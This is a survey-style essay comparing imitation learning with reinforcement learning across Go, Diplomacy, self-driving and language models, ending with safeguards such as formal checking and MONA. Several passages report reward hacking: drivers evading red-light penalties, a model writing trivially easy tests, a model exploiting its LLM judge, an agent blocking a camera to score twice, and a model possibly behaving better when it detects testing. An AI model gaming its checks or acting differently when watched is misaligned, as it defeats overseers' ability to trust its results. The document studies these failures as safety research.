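DeepMind first trained a neural network for its Go program AlphaGo to imitate human players by predicting their moves in 30 million positions, according to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026). The games were by top amateurs, Quanta Magazine (2017) reports. The program then improved by playing against itself, and in March 2016 it beat Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 international titles, four games to one.

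AlphaGo's 37th move in the second game startled the professional commentators. Its model of human play gave the move about one chance in 10,000, but the program searched many possible continuations and rated the move highest. An agent that always makes such a move has a KL divergence of 9.2 nats from its demonstrators at that point in the game. A tight limit on KL divergence would have ruled the move out, while a rule that only kept the program within the support of the human model would have allowed it.

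AlphaGo Zero (2017) used no human games. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, describe how it learned, starting from random play:

1. In each position, the program simulates 1,600 continuations. A neural network suggests which moves to explore and estimates who is winning.
2. The program plays a move, favoring those that the search explored most.
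3. After the game, training adjusts the network to predict both the search's preferences and the winner.

Apart from a small term that keeps the network's weights from growing too large, training minimizes

(z − v)² − Σ π(a) · ln p(a)

where z is the result (1 for a win, −1 for a loss), v is the network's prediction of it, π(a) is the search's preference for move a, and p(a) is the probability the network gave that move. The second term would train an ordinary imitator if π came from human players. Here it comes from the program's own search, which usually picks much better moves than the network does alone. So the network always has a slightly better player to copy, much as the assistant does in Christiano's scheme.

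For comparison, Silver and colleagues trained a network with the same design as AlphaGo Zero's on human expert games. It predicted experts' moves better than AlphaGo Zero's network did, and at first it also played better. Within 24 hours of training, the self-taught AlphaGo Zero was beating it. *Neural Networks for Chess* (2022) puts the eventual gap at about 500 Elo points, which means AlphaGo Zero would win about 95% of games.

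After three days and 4.9 million games against itself, AlphaGo Zero won 100 games to 0 against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated Lee Sedol. Silver and colleagues then trained a larger version for 40 days and rated it against its predecessors.

| Program | Learned from human games? | Elo rating |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Fan (beat the European champion, 2015) | Yes | 3,144 |
| AlphaGo Lee (beat Lee Sedol, 2016) | Yes | 3,739 |
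| AlphaGo Master (beat top professionals 60–0 online, 2017) | Yes | 4,858 |
| AlphaGo Zero | No | 5,185 |
| AlphaGo Zero's network, without lookahead | No | 3,055 |

AlphaGo Master is the most informative comparison because it used the same algorithm and architecture as AlphaGo Zero, but with human games and handcrafted features added. No professional could beat it, so learning from people didn't limit a program to the human level once it could also learn by trial. But it lost by 89 games to 11 to AlphaGo Zero, which had learned by trial alone. Learning from people left it weaker, although the handcrafted features may account for some of the gap.

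AlphaGo Zero also rediscovered much of what people knew, including standard corner sequences that professionals play. It later preferred variations on them that nobody had known.

### Diplomacy

Self-play works well in two-player games where one side's gain is the other's loss. With enough computation, it finds a strategy that doesn't lose on average in a balanced game, whatever the opponent does. *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues, 2022) explains that this guarantee disappears when players need each other's help, because there may be countless workable conventions for cooperating and people use only a few. For example, agents that learned to talk only by talking to copies of themselves would almost certainly not end up speaking English.

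In Diplomacy, seven players compete for 34 supply centers on a map of Europe, and it is very hard to win without cooperating. In the "no-press" version, players can't talk, so they have to show their intentions through their moves, for example by supporting a neighbor's attack. DORA, an agent that learned by self-play alone, was superhuman in a two-player version of the game and did very well with copies of itself, but it played the full game poorly with anyone else.

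One remedy is to reward an agent for winning while penalizing it for straying from a model of human play. If u is the expected score, π the agent's policy and τ the human model, the agent maximizes

u(π) − λ · KL(π ‖ τ)

If the other players' behavior stays fixed, the best policy gives each action a probability proportional to

τ(a) · e^(u(a)/λ)

Suppose people choose one move 1% of the time and another the remaining 99%, and the rare move would raise the expected score by 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1. The agent plays the rare move 1.6% of the time when λ is 0.1 and 60% of the time when λ is 0.01.

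*Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search* (2021) applied this penalty to an agent's lookahead during play. With λ at 0.1, the agent predicted human moves about as accurately as a pure imitator and scored much higher when playing against it.

Bakhtin and colleagues extended the penalty to self-play training and made the agent assume that other players vary in how closely they follow the human model. They entered two versions of the resulting agent, Diplodocus, in a 200-game tournament with 62 people. Each game had one program and six people, who didn't know which player was the program. An average player would score about 14%.

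| Agent | How it learned | Average score | Rank among the 43 who played at least five games |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diplodocus-High | Self-play, with a stronger pull toward human play | 27% | 1 |
| Diplodocus-Low | Self-play, with a weaker pull for some simulated players | 26% | 3 |
| BRBot | Training against imitators of people | 23% | 6 |
| DORA | Self-play alone | 13% | 32 |

Bakhtin and colleagues warn that the margins of error are too wide to show that Diplodocus beats the best human players, but the gap between Diplodocus and DORA is much larger. Three expert players reviewed the games without knowing which agent was which, and each said they would most like to cooperate with a version of Diplodocus.

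Starting from human play wasn't enough. Another agent began as an imitator but drifted away from human conventions after training by ordinary self-play. It scored 15% against a mixed group of programs, compared with 28% to 29% for Diplodocus and 6% for an older imitator.

But Diplodocus is weak evidence for tight conservatism. After the first turn, it chose its own moves with λ at only 0.0001. At that setting, raising a move's expected score by 0.001 makes it about 22,000 times more likely relative to the alternative. The human model put little restraint on the agent's own moves and helped mainly by giving it a realistic picture of the other players.

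### Driving

Imitation works well for ordinary driving but badly in rare situations. In *Imitation Is Not Enough*, Lu, Fu and colleagues (2022) trained several driving models on more than 100,000 miles of recorded driving in San Francisco and tested them in simulation. They counted a drive as a failure if the car hit something or left the road. The reward was only for keeping clear of other road users and the road's edge.

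| Learner | Failures, all drives | Failures, hardest 1% | Distance covered, relative to the human driver |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain copying | 4.4% | 9.7% | 99% |
| Imitation with practice in the simulator | 2.5% | 7.3% | 100% |
| Reward alone | 6.7% | 5.3% | 78% |
| Copying plus reward | 3.4% | 3.7% | 95% |

The driving system that learned from reward alone did better than the imitators on the hardest drives and worse on the rest. It swerved, accelerated abruptly and made slow progress, since it wasn't rewarded for making headway. Combining imitation with reward worked best on the most dangerous drives.

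By 2025, faster simulators had made self-play much stronger. Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues trained a driver called Gigaflow on 1.6 billion simulated kilometers, or about 9,500 years of driving, in under ten days (*Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play*, 2025). It was trained without any human driving data and outperformed the best specialist systems on three benchmarks. On the benchmark built from Waymo's recordings, it had 187 collisions in 44,097 scenes, and the researchers judged that only five were both avoidable and Gigaflow's fault.

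In a separate test, Gigaflow averaged more than 3 million kilometers between incidents. Americans average about 829,000 kilometers per police-reported crash, but the comparison favors Gigaflow because every other road user in the simulation was a copy of Gigaflow with settings adjusted for safety.

*Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* (Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct comparison of imitation, self-play and a mixture of the two. The self-play drivers got 1 point for reaching a destination and lost 1 for crashing or leaving the road. Some were also penalized for differing from a model of human driving. The researchers tested each driver in 10,000 new scenes, first among recorded human traffic and then among copies of itself.

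| Driver | Human driving used | At-fault collisions among recorded people | Collisions among copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitator | 30 minutes | 12.5% | 9.5% |
| Imitator | 52 days | 1.6% | 6.1% |
| Self-play alone | None | 2.1% | 1.0% |
| Self-play with human penalty | 30 minutes | 0.7% | 0.2% |

The penalty also made crashes less severe. The impact changed a vehicle's speed by more than 15 miles per hour in 23.3% of at-fault collisions with self-play alone, but in 2.0% with the penalty. Drivers trained with the penalty kept a greater distance from other cars and yielded more at intersections. They took an average of 6.4 seconds per scene, while those trained with self-play alone rushed through in 3.8.

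Unlike the Diplomacy penalty, the one Cornelisse and colleagues used, KL(τ ‖ π), puts the human model first. It penalizes a driver more for failing to do what people do than for doing something new. Suppose a driver copies people 90% of the time and does something no person would do the other 10%. Its penalty is only 0.105λ, while the Diplomacy penalty would be infinite. So the method makes a driver more human-like without confining it to human actions.

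*TerraZero* (2026) criticizes an earlier method of this kind for keeping drivers close to recorded behavior when self-play could explore beyond it. In the tests by Cornelisse and colleagues, staying close to recorded behavior was an advantage. However, those tests use recordings in place of real people, and recordings can't react to an unusual driver. This may make unusual driving look more dangerous than it is, or hide problems it would cause.

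Self-play's lead over imitation also depends on the rest of the system. Rowe, Girgis and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving*, trained the same camera-based planner either on human driving or by copying a self-play driver. A simple planner scored 33.2 with self-play and 20.7 with human driving. A stronger planner scored 38.5 with self-play and 35.7 with human driving, or 38.1 with human driving plus extra simulated data. In scenes the benchmark classes as extreme, the stronger planner scored 32.5 with human driving and 21.6 with self-play, which is evidence against a general rule that learning by trial works better in rare situations.

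### What Go has that most work lacks

The rules of Go are enough to simulate the game perfectly, so AlphaGo Zero could practice on the actual game. It also needed the rules to look ahead during play. Without lookahead, its network rated slightly below AlphaGo Fan and 2,130 points below the full program. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) notes that this reliance on exact rules makes the method hard to apply elsewhere.

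Driving simulators are only approximations. Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026), in *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, tried to build a system like Gigaflow for the Estonian city of Tartu. Their drivers made no meaningful progress in a different simulator until training included cars that responded unpredictably to steering and acceleration. Even then, they scored about 30 out of 100 on a benchmark where Gigaflow had scored 93. This may be partly because their networks were a tenth the size of Gigaflow's and had far less practice.

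Go's score is exact too. A player wants to win, so a strange move that wins has no hidden drawback. The Tartu team had to write its score by hand, with a penalty for crossing a stop line at a red light. Each line covered only the lane entering the intersection, so the drivers learned to go around it through the oncoming lane and run the light without a penalty. This accounted for about 16% of the 110 red-light violations the team inspected. Most of the rest came from a difference between the benchmark's rule and the one used in training.

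A Go move can also work without the opponent understanding it, but drivers have to anticipate each other. *Building reliable sim driving agents by scaling self-play* (2025) points out that most of self-play's successes are in purely or almost purely competitive games, and that driving probably isn't one. In 63 tests where a car on a side road met one on a main road, the Tartu drivers never collided. But the car on the main road gave way 59% of the time, and hiding the stop lines changed what happened in only one test. The drivers had developed their own convention for who goes first, so a human driver who expected the side road to yield would be in danger.

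Other work falls at different points between these cases. Searching for a proof is much like Go, because a computer can check every step and nobody has to predict the next one. Negotiating a contract is much more like Diplomacy, with the added difficulty that nobody has a reliable simulator of the other side or an exact score for the result. A developer who gives up human examples should expect to gain far more from the first than from the second. (Language models, which learn from human text before any reinforcement learning, are a separate case.)

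### The Era of Experience and a reply

Silver and Sutton, who advocate learning "predominantly" from experience, expect the gains in Go to extend much further. They write that in mathematics, coding and science, the knowledge extracted from human data is "rapidly approaching a ..." (quoted in Crouse, 2025, *Is ‘The Era of Experience’ Upon Us?*). According to Physics World, Silver, who also led the work on AlphaGo Zero, told an audience in Heidelberg that the deepest question is how an AI can learn to solve problems for itself, and that supplying the knowledge people already have doesn't answer it.

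The best drivers in Cornelisse and colleagues' comparison learned predominantly from simulated practice. They had about 63 years of it, roughly a million times as much as the half hour of human driving they used. But the results don't show that human data sets a ceiling, because the imitator was still improving at the largest amount of data tested. Its at-fault collision rate fell from 12.5% with 30 minutes of data to 6.9% with 3 hours, 3.3% with 30 hours and 1.6% with 52 days. The results do show that improving through imitation takes a lot of human data. The evidence for a ceiling is stronger in Go, but it comes from one network and one fixed collection of games.

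Byrnes doubts that imitators can copy years of learning. In *“The Era of Experience” has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, he agrees with Silver and Sutton that the powerful AI of the future will be reinforcement learning agents, but strongly disagrees with them that making these agents obey people or care about human welfare is a straightforward problem with a known solution. In *Foom & Doom 2*, he argues that programmers will write the agents' rewards in code, not natural language, so agents that satisfy the letter of a reward while defeating its purpose will again be a serious problem.

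The Tartu drivers are a small example of what he means. People understand "don't run red lights" without further explanation, but the code penalized cars only for touching a line. Sisask and colleagues can repair that rule by also penalizing cars for being in the intersection on red. They have not yet found a general way to compute whether a driver gave way at a stop line, and they suggest learning that from human driving instead.

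## What reward training adds to models that predict human text

Developers train language models first by imitation and then by reward, so researchers can compare the same model before and after it is trained to do more than imitate people.

The first stage, pretraining, fits the model to human text. *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) explains how developers measure the fit, using the example "I really like chocolate". They give the model the first three words and take the negative natural logarithm of the probability it assigns to "chocolate". A probability of 50% gives 0.69, and 5% gives 3.0. The pretraining loss is the average of these values over a whole text.

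The second stage is reinforcement learning. Before it, developers often have the model imitate examples of good answers. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that reinforcement learning teaches models to solve science problems, write code and behave as helpful, honest and harmless assistants. In mathematics and programming, a computer can supply the reward by comparing the model's answer with a known one or by running tests on its code. A right answer earns the same reward whether or not a person would have reached it that way.

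Researchers agree that reward training makes models much better at these problems, but they disagree about how. Some think it only makes the model more likely to produce solutions it could already produce. In that case it works much like best-of-n sampling, and the trained model outperforms its demonstrators by doing things they might have done. Others think it creates abilities the base model lacks, in which case at least part of the gain would come from departing from demonstrated behavior.

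### What a model can do in 256 tries

The usual way to test this is pass@k, the chance that at least one of k tries succeeds. If a model solves a problem with probability P on each independent try, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − P)^k

If a model solves a problem 1% of the time, its pass@1 is 1%, but its pass@256 (the chance that at least one of 256 attempts succeeds) is 92%. So pass@1 measures how well a model usually does, while pass@256 roughly measures what it can do at all.

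Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) started the dispute with *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* As Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) summarize the result in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, reward training often raised pass@1, but at large k the trained models did no better than their base models and sometimes did worse. In an example from Cai, Fang and colleagues' own experiments, ordinary reward training raised a small Llama model's pass@1 on a set of mathematics problems from 9.2% to 12.4%, while its pass@256 fell from 73.6% to 55.4%.

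Training can make a model more likely to solve a problem in one try (pass@1) but less likely to solve it at least once in 256 tries (pass@256), averaged over a set of problems. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) explain in *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* that this can happen because training can make a model's chances of success more uneven across problems. Suppose a base model solves each of two problems 5% of the time. Its pass@1 is 5% and its pass@256 is almost 100%. Training then raises its success rate to 90% on the first problem and lowers it to zero on the second. Pass@1 rises to 45%, but pass@256 falls to 50%.

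Reward training would still be very valuable if this were all it did. A model that is right once in 256 tries is of no benefit to users who can't check its answers, and those who can would have to pay for all 256.

Pass@k also counts a base model's lucky guesses as correct. Researchers often test models on AIME, an American school mathematics competition whose answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999. On such a question, 256 random guesses would include the right answer about 23% of the time. Cai and colleagues cite work that judges the reasoning as well as the final answer, and reward training looks better by that measure.

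### Why failed attempts teach nothing

One reason to expect reward training to stay near the base model is that the model learns from its own attempts, so it can't learn a solution it never tries.

In Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a widely used training method, the model attempts each problem several times. Each attempt i gets a reward r of 1 if it succeeds and 0 if it fails, and training makes the attempt more or less likely in proportion to its advantage:

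advantage(i) = ( r(i) − average reward ) / standard deviation of the rewards

If one of eight attempts succeeds, its advantage is 2.65 and each failure's is −0.38, so the model shifts toward the successful attempt. If all eight fail, every reward equals the average and every advantage is zero. (A tiny number added to the denominator prevents division by zero.) Cai and colleagues point out that the model therefore learns nothing from the hardest problems, where it most needs something new.

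A language model gives almost any text some probability, but in practice the number of attempts limits which solutions turn up. In groups of eight attempts, a solution with a probability of one in 1,000 turns up in about one group in 125, and a solution with a probability of one in a million turns up in about one group in 125,000.

The limit can move during training, because a model that has learned to solve one problem may start to succeed occasionally at a slightly harder one. Liu, Diao and colleagues (2025) argue in *ProRL* that long, carefully controlled reward training does expand what a model can solve. Shorter or cruder training may not, partly because GRPO can end up merely favoring answers that were already common unless rare correct answers get enough weight, as He, Fried and Welleck (2025) show in *Rewarding the Unlikely*.

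### Sixty worked solutions

Cai and colleagues tried to move the limit by showing the model a few solutions that it couldn't find. They ran three rounds of training, each with the same steps:

1. The model attempts every training problem 256 times. The researchers record which attempt first succeeds, and repeat this with three random seeds.
2. They choose ten problems that the model solves only after more than 32 attempts, and ten that it doesn't solve at all. A teacher model writes out solutions, and the model learns to imitate them.
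3. The model trains by GRPO on a mixture of problems, including some it can already solve and some at or beyond its limit.

They did this with five models of 7 or 8 billion parameters and compared the results with ordinary reward training. The table shows some of the pass@256 scores.

| Model and test | Before | Ordinary reward training | With the teacher's solutions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, MATH500 | 73.6% | 55.4% | 88.0% |
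| Qwen2.5 7B, AIME 2024 | 40.0% | 26.7% | 52.2% |
| Qwen3 8B, AIME 2025 | 12.2% | 36.7% | 33.3% |
| Average change, all models and tests | | −0.5 points | +9.8 points |

Before training, the five models had 538 cases in which a model failed to solve a test problem within 256 attempts. After training with the new method, the models solved 226 of those cases but failed on 38 they could solve before, leaving 350 unsolved.

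This is good evidence that a model's limit isn't fixed, but it doesn't show that reward alone can raise it. The improvement depended on at most 60 worked solutions per model, which were themselves demonstrations. The model may have surpassed its earlier demonstrators because it had a new one, the teacher. Cai and colleagues didn't test a version with the teacher's solutions but without the reward training, so the experiment can't show how much each contributed.

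By contrast, ordinary reward training tripled Qwen3's pass@256 without a teacher and did slightly better than the new method. This may be because Qwen3 already had some of the necessary skills from earlier training but seldom used them. At least three of the five starting models, including the Llama model, had further training after pretraining, so these results aren't a clean test of how far a model can go from human text alone. The Qwen2.5 model in the table is a plain base model, and its results fit the pessimistic view of ordinary reward training.

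### New abilities from old steps

Wang and colleagues argue that reward training creates new abilities, but they concede much of the opposing view when they explain how. They think a model can learn to solve long problems just by getting better at steps it can already do.

Suppose a problem has five steps and the model gets each right 30% of the time. It solves the whole problem 0.24% of the time (0.3^5). If training raises its success rate on each step to 70%, it solves the whole problem 16.8% of the time (0.7^5). The model has learned no new kind of step, but a problem that looked impossible now takes it about six attempts on average.

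To test this, Wang and colleagues invented four systems of symbols with their own rules, so the models couldn't have memorized the answers from pretraining text. One system was based on the moves of a Rubik's Cube and another on a cipher machine. The researchers trained Llama, Qwen and Gemma models by GRPO on 12,800 single-step examples, then tested them on 800 problems with two to five steps, lengths they had never trained on. The success rate on whole problems correlated with the product of the success rates on individual steps, with correlations between 0.69 and 0.96. After training, the models solved some problems they had previously failed on every attempt. They also got worse at some problems, including a few single steps, because training maximizes the average reward and can sacrifice one skill for another.

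Whether this counts as a new ability depends on the definition. Wang and colleagues say a model lacks an ability if it fails "despite exhaustive sampling", giving 128 attempts as an example of a large sample. By this standard, a success rate of 0.24% is effectively zero. But a model with that rate has about a 27% chance of succeeding at least once in 128 attempts, and 91% in 1,000. Someone who shares Yue and colleagues' view could fairly reply that the base model could already produce the solution.

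The disagreement over the word matters less as problems get longer. If a problem takes 20 steps and the base model gets each one right 30% of the time, it would need about 29 billion attempts per success, which is too many to sample in practice. If training raises each step to 95%, the model succeeds in 36% of attempts, even though the base model could already take every step. This gain is much larger than best-of-n can provide, because training rewards the steps separately, while best-of-n works only if a whole attempt comes out right.

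Small changes multiply across steps, as they do with a quantilizer that picks afresh at every step. Training has made no single step more than 3.2 times as likely, but it has made one particular sequence of 20 steps ten billion times as likely. Over the whole problem, the trained model is about 19 nats from the base model, assuming its wrong answers keep their relative frequencies.

### The penalty for leaving the base model

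Many training methods limit this drift. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision*, a survey by Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026), describes the standard form of GRPO, in which the model loses reward in proportion to its KL divergence from a reference model, usually a copy of itself from before the reward training. The penalty works like the one in Diplodocus's training, and a constant β sets its strength. If success earns 1 and failure earns 0, the model earns the most reward after the penalty when its odds of success are e^(1/β) times its original odds.

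| Success rate before training | β = 1 | β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.27% | 96% |
| 1 in a million | 0.0003% | 2.2% |

A strong penalty prevents nearly all the improvement. A weaker one lets the model rely on solutions that were rare, but still mostly rules out those that were almost unheard of. The weaker penalty suits a developer who wants distributional conservatism well, but it treats rare good solutions and rare bad ones alike whenever both get the reward.

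If a developer drops the penalty, GRPO still stops encouraging an action within a single update once the action has become a fraction ε more likely than before. This limits only the speed of change, so with ε at 0.2, a hundred updates could still make an action about 80 million times as likely.

Cohen and colleagues reported that the developers of all the leading language models of 2024 used a KL penalty. A standard recipe that includes the penalty is weak evidence about how the leading models of 2026 were trained, since a developer can set β close to zero or leave the term out. Developers also have less commercial reason to keep the penalty when a computer checks the answers correctly, because further optimization then doesn't eventually lower quality, and the penalty can reduce performance.

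### What the companies' loss figures show

In late 2026 OpenAI and then Anthropic published figures that help separate the effects of pretraining and reward training in their largest models. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), argues that most techniques in modern AI are ways of "harnessing" the intelligence that comes from training a predictor on a very large amount of data. He wants developers to compare their models' pretraining loss and to use it in shared safety standards.

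OpenAI measured the loss of 13 base models, starting with GPT-3.5, on a fixed set of code from its own codebase that it had kept out of their training. Cotra and Denain (2026) found, in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for the AI evaluator METR, that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, which is about seven times as fast.

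By this measure, imitation was improving faster in 2026 than in any of the previous three years, which is evidence against Silver and Sutton's claim that developers are close to the limit of the knowledge they can extract from human data. Lorica (2026) writes in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that improvements in loss have accompanied advances in reasoning, mathematics and cybersecurity, and that Pachocki thinks a similar burst of breakthroughs in AI training algorithms could come as early as 2027.

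Kaplan replied with Anthropic's own figures and argued that loss is an incomplete measure of a model's capability. He compared each model's loss with its score on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one number. The table takes his figures from 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a detailed Chinese news report on his article.

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
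|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.761 | 176.4 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | 0.279 | 132.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.250 | 169.9 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 0.237 | 179.4 |
| Anthropic's internal model, November 2026 | 0.225 | 186.3 |

Anthropic and OpenAI's losses aren't comparable because each company uses its own data and units (Faisal, 2026, *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*), so the table doesn't show that Claude predicts text better than GPT. The scores aren't strictly comparable either, because Anthropic tested Claude in its best internal configuration and OpenAI's models in their public one.

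Among OpenAI's models, though, GPT-4o and o1 were almost equally good at predicting code after pretraining, yet o1 scored 15.5 points higher. o3 scored 22 points higher than GPT-4o with a loss only 0.002 lower. GPT-4.5 was clearly the best predictor of the four early models, but it scored just 10 points higher than GPT-4o, below both o1 and o3. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 10.5 points higher than Claude 3.5 Sonnet at the same loss. Kaplan concludes that loss tends to set a lower bound on what a model can do, but no upper bound.

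Not all of those gains come from reward training itself. Models such as o1 also write out long chains of reasoning before they answer, so they use far more computation on each question. Reward training teaches them to use that computation well, but a capability score can't separate the effect of the training from the effect of the extra computation.

The figures also don't settle whether reward training creates new abilities. A capability index measures how a model usually performs, which is closer to pass@1 than to pass@256. GPT-4o's base model might have matched o1 on many of the same problems if it had tried each one hundreds of times and someone had picked out the right answers. The loss figures show that reward training greatly improves the performance of models that imitate equally well, but they would be the same whether it made existing solutions more likely or created new ones.

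### Two speedups

Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that OpenAI's pretraining loss changed little in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. He infers that OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025, except for the larger GPT-4.5, came almost entirely from what it did after pretraining, which includes reward training. Pretraining improved again from GPT-5.3 on.

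Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* fits this account. The best score on Epoch's index rose almost twice as fast over two years as over the two years before. The pace changed around April 2024, roughly when developers adopted reasoning models and put more effort into reinforcement learning.

In *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024, still updated), the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist looked at each company separately and found that the 2024 speedup came from OpenAI's models. Anthropic's models did not speed up until late 2025, when their pace of progress also roughly doubled. Many people attribute the second speedup to AI agents helping with AI research, but nostalgebraist suggests it could instead be the same gain from reward training, reaching Anthropic a year later.

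Anthropic's base models also improved, with their loss falling from 0.279 in February 2025 to 0.250 in April 2026, so reward training may not account for all of the progress. But the relationship between loss and capability isn't fixed. When OpenAI's loss began to fall several times faster in 2026, its capability scores didn't rise correspondingly faster, according to 机器之心's summary of METR's analysis. Mowshowitz quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky as saying that nobody on Earth had predicted which capabilities would appear at which level of loss.

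### Low loss and human-likeness

Loss is a poor measure of how closely a model resembles people, for several reasons. A developer therefore can't use it to track exactly how far reward training moves the model away from that resemblance.

OpenAI's figures cover only its own code. A model can get better at predicting one company's programs without getting better at predicting what a nurse or a judge would write. If AI tools wrote some of that code, a lower loss partly reflects better prediction of other AI systems. The same is true of training text that includes AI writing, which makes the base distribution less human.

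Large improvements on a few important words also barely change the average loss. Suppose one word in a thousand decides whether a proof works, and a model goes from giving the right word a 50% probability to giving it 99%. Its average loss falls by only 0.0007, a third of the difference between o1 and o3. Conversely, a model could reduce its loss considerably by learning where a company's programmers put their line breaks.

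Some of the change over time may come from the measurement. OpenAI has changed how it splits text into tokens, and Mowshowitz mentions a concern that the chart doesn't correct for this. He also reports that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects the curve's shape is an artifact. Mowshowitz doubts it, though he notes that OpenAI acknowledges it has little test data. Kaplan objects to basing limits on loss partly because developers could make their loss look worse without weakening the finished model, for example by changing how they reduce the learning rate at the end of pretraining.

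The published losses were measured before reward training, so they can't show how closely the finished model's output resembles human text. To find that out, a developer would have to measure the KL divergence between the finished model and its base model on the tasks the finished model is used for.

### Where the misbehavior comes from

Some evidence suggests that imitation is the safer choice when a developer could get the same performance from better imitation or more reward training. Anthropic put four models through the same round of training after pretraining, then used an automated audit to score how much misaligned behavior each one showed, with lower scores being better. The smallest model, Claude Haiku 5.5, scored 3.19, Sonnet 5.5 3.10, Opus 5.5 2.79 and Fable 5.2 2.67, so models with stronger pretraining behaved better.

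Kaplan's explanation is that a model that has learned more from pretraining generalizes better from alignment training. Reward training can also make a model less aligned. Anthropic runs thousands of reinforcement learning environments, and a mistake in the reward of just one can teach a model to pursue high scores at the expense of what people wanted. 机器之心 reports that such flawed environments were connected with some of the company's recent alignment incidents.

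Kaplan calls the evidence preliminary. Fable 5.2 was also the most likely of the four to notice that it was being tested, so it may have scored low partly because it behaved better when it noticed. Stronger pretraining can also make models harder to monitor, because as loss falls, they can do more tasks without writing out their reasoning. A better imitator could therefore behave better on average, but its misbehavior could be harder to detect.

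### A conjecture in four dimensions

In December 2026, OpenAI announced that its AI had disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture, according to Paktechstan. Nobody had checked the proof yet. The conjecture holds that if a smooth four-dimensional shape can be matched continuously with a sphere, it can also be matched smoothly, without creases. Topologists had worked on it for decades.

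If the proof is correct, a system that started from human text will have surpassed its best demonstrator and the whole group as it stood. Even then, the proof alone wouldn't show how much of the work required departing from demonstrated behavior. It could be an extreme case of what Wang and colleagues found, a very long chain of steps that a good topologist might take, each reliable enough for the whole chain to be correct. Or it could depend on an idea that the base model would essentially never have tried, like AlphaGo's 37th move against Lee Sedol but much rarer.

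OpenAI has the base model, so it could feed the finished proof to that model and measure the probability of each step. Yue and colleagues used perplexity similarly as part of their argument that reward-trained models stay within the reach of their base models. If the least likely step had a probability of one in 50, a system kept fairly close to the base model might have found the same proof, provided it was good at judging its own steps. If the probability was one in a trillion, a tight limit on departing from the base model would have prevented the system from finding the proof.

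## Which limited departures could be safe

Closeness to demonstrated behavior is only one reason to trust what an AI produces. Mathematicians can accept a proof, for example, if a computer has checked every step, however unlikely the base model was to write it. Researchers have proposed safeguards that don't rely on closeness, and some of them let an AI do things its demonstrators never did.

### Checking the result before using it

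A mathematician can state a theorem in a formal language, and a fairly simple program can verify that each line of a proposed proof follows from earlier ones. The agent may search for the proof in any way, including ways no person would try. Developers give up almost no performance, but stating problems formally takes work.

The guarantee covers only the formal statement, which may not be what anyone meant. For example, a proof that a control program never overloads a bridge applies only to a mathematical model of the bridge. The check also doesn't cover how the agent behaved while it searched. An agent could break into other computers for extra processing power before it submits anything, so developers still have to contain the search.

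Software is harder to check than proofs because tests cover only some of the inputs. A program that fails on 1% of inputs has a 37% chance of passing 100 randomly chosen tests, so training an agent to pass tests can reward it for faulty programs. The problem gets worse if the agent influences the tests. In *MONA*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) had a Gemini language model write ten tests for a programming problem and then write the program. They rewarded it for writing correct tests and for passing them. With ordinary reinforcement learning, the model learned to write correct but very easy tests. It earned a high score, but its programs did badly on better tests the researchers had held back.

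A second language model can act as the judge where no fixed rule works, but the first model can learn to exploit it. In *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026) trained a small model on school mathematics problems with a somewhat larger model as judge. The small model learned to exploit the judge even though the judge had access to the right answers, and the small model's true score collapsed.

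Much valuable work can't be checked in advance. A doctor learns whether a treatment plan works by treating the patient, and a company learns whether an acquisition was wise only years later. For work like this, someone has to judge the agent's actions before seeing their results.

### Approving actions for foreseeable merit

MONA stands for myopic optimization with non-myopic approval. At each step, ordinary reinforcement learning favors the action with the highest

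reward now + expected later rewards

while MONA favors the action with the highest

reward now + approval

Approval is an overseer's prediction of how useful the action will be, made without seeing its results. The agent may do something nobody has ever done, as long as the overseer can see why it would help.

Farquhar and colleagues illustrate the difference with a grid game called Camera Dropbox. The agent earns 1 point for pushing a box into a hole and loses 0.01 points per move. The game ends when a camera detects a box going in, but an agent that first blocks the camera with one box can score twice. Ordinary reinforcement learning gives the blocking move credit for the extra point earned later. MONA gives it credit based only on the overseer's judgment of the move, and the overseer sees no merit in blocking a camera. Using the original team's published data, Heath (2026) reports in *Extending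 MONA in Camera Dropbox* that an ordinary learner cheated 91.5% of the time and played as intended 7.7% of the time, while a MONA learner never cheated and played as intended 99.9% of the time.

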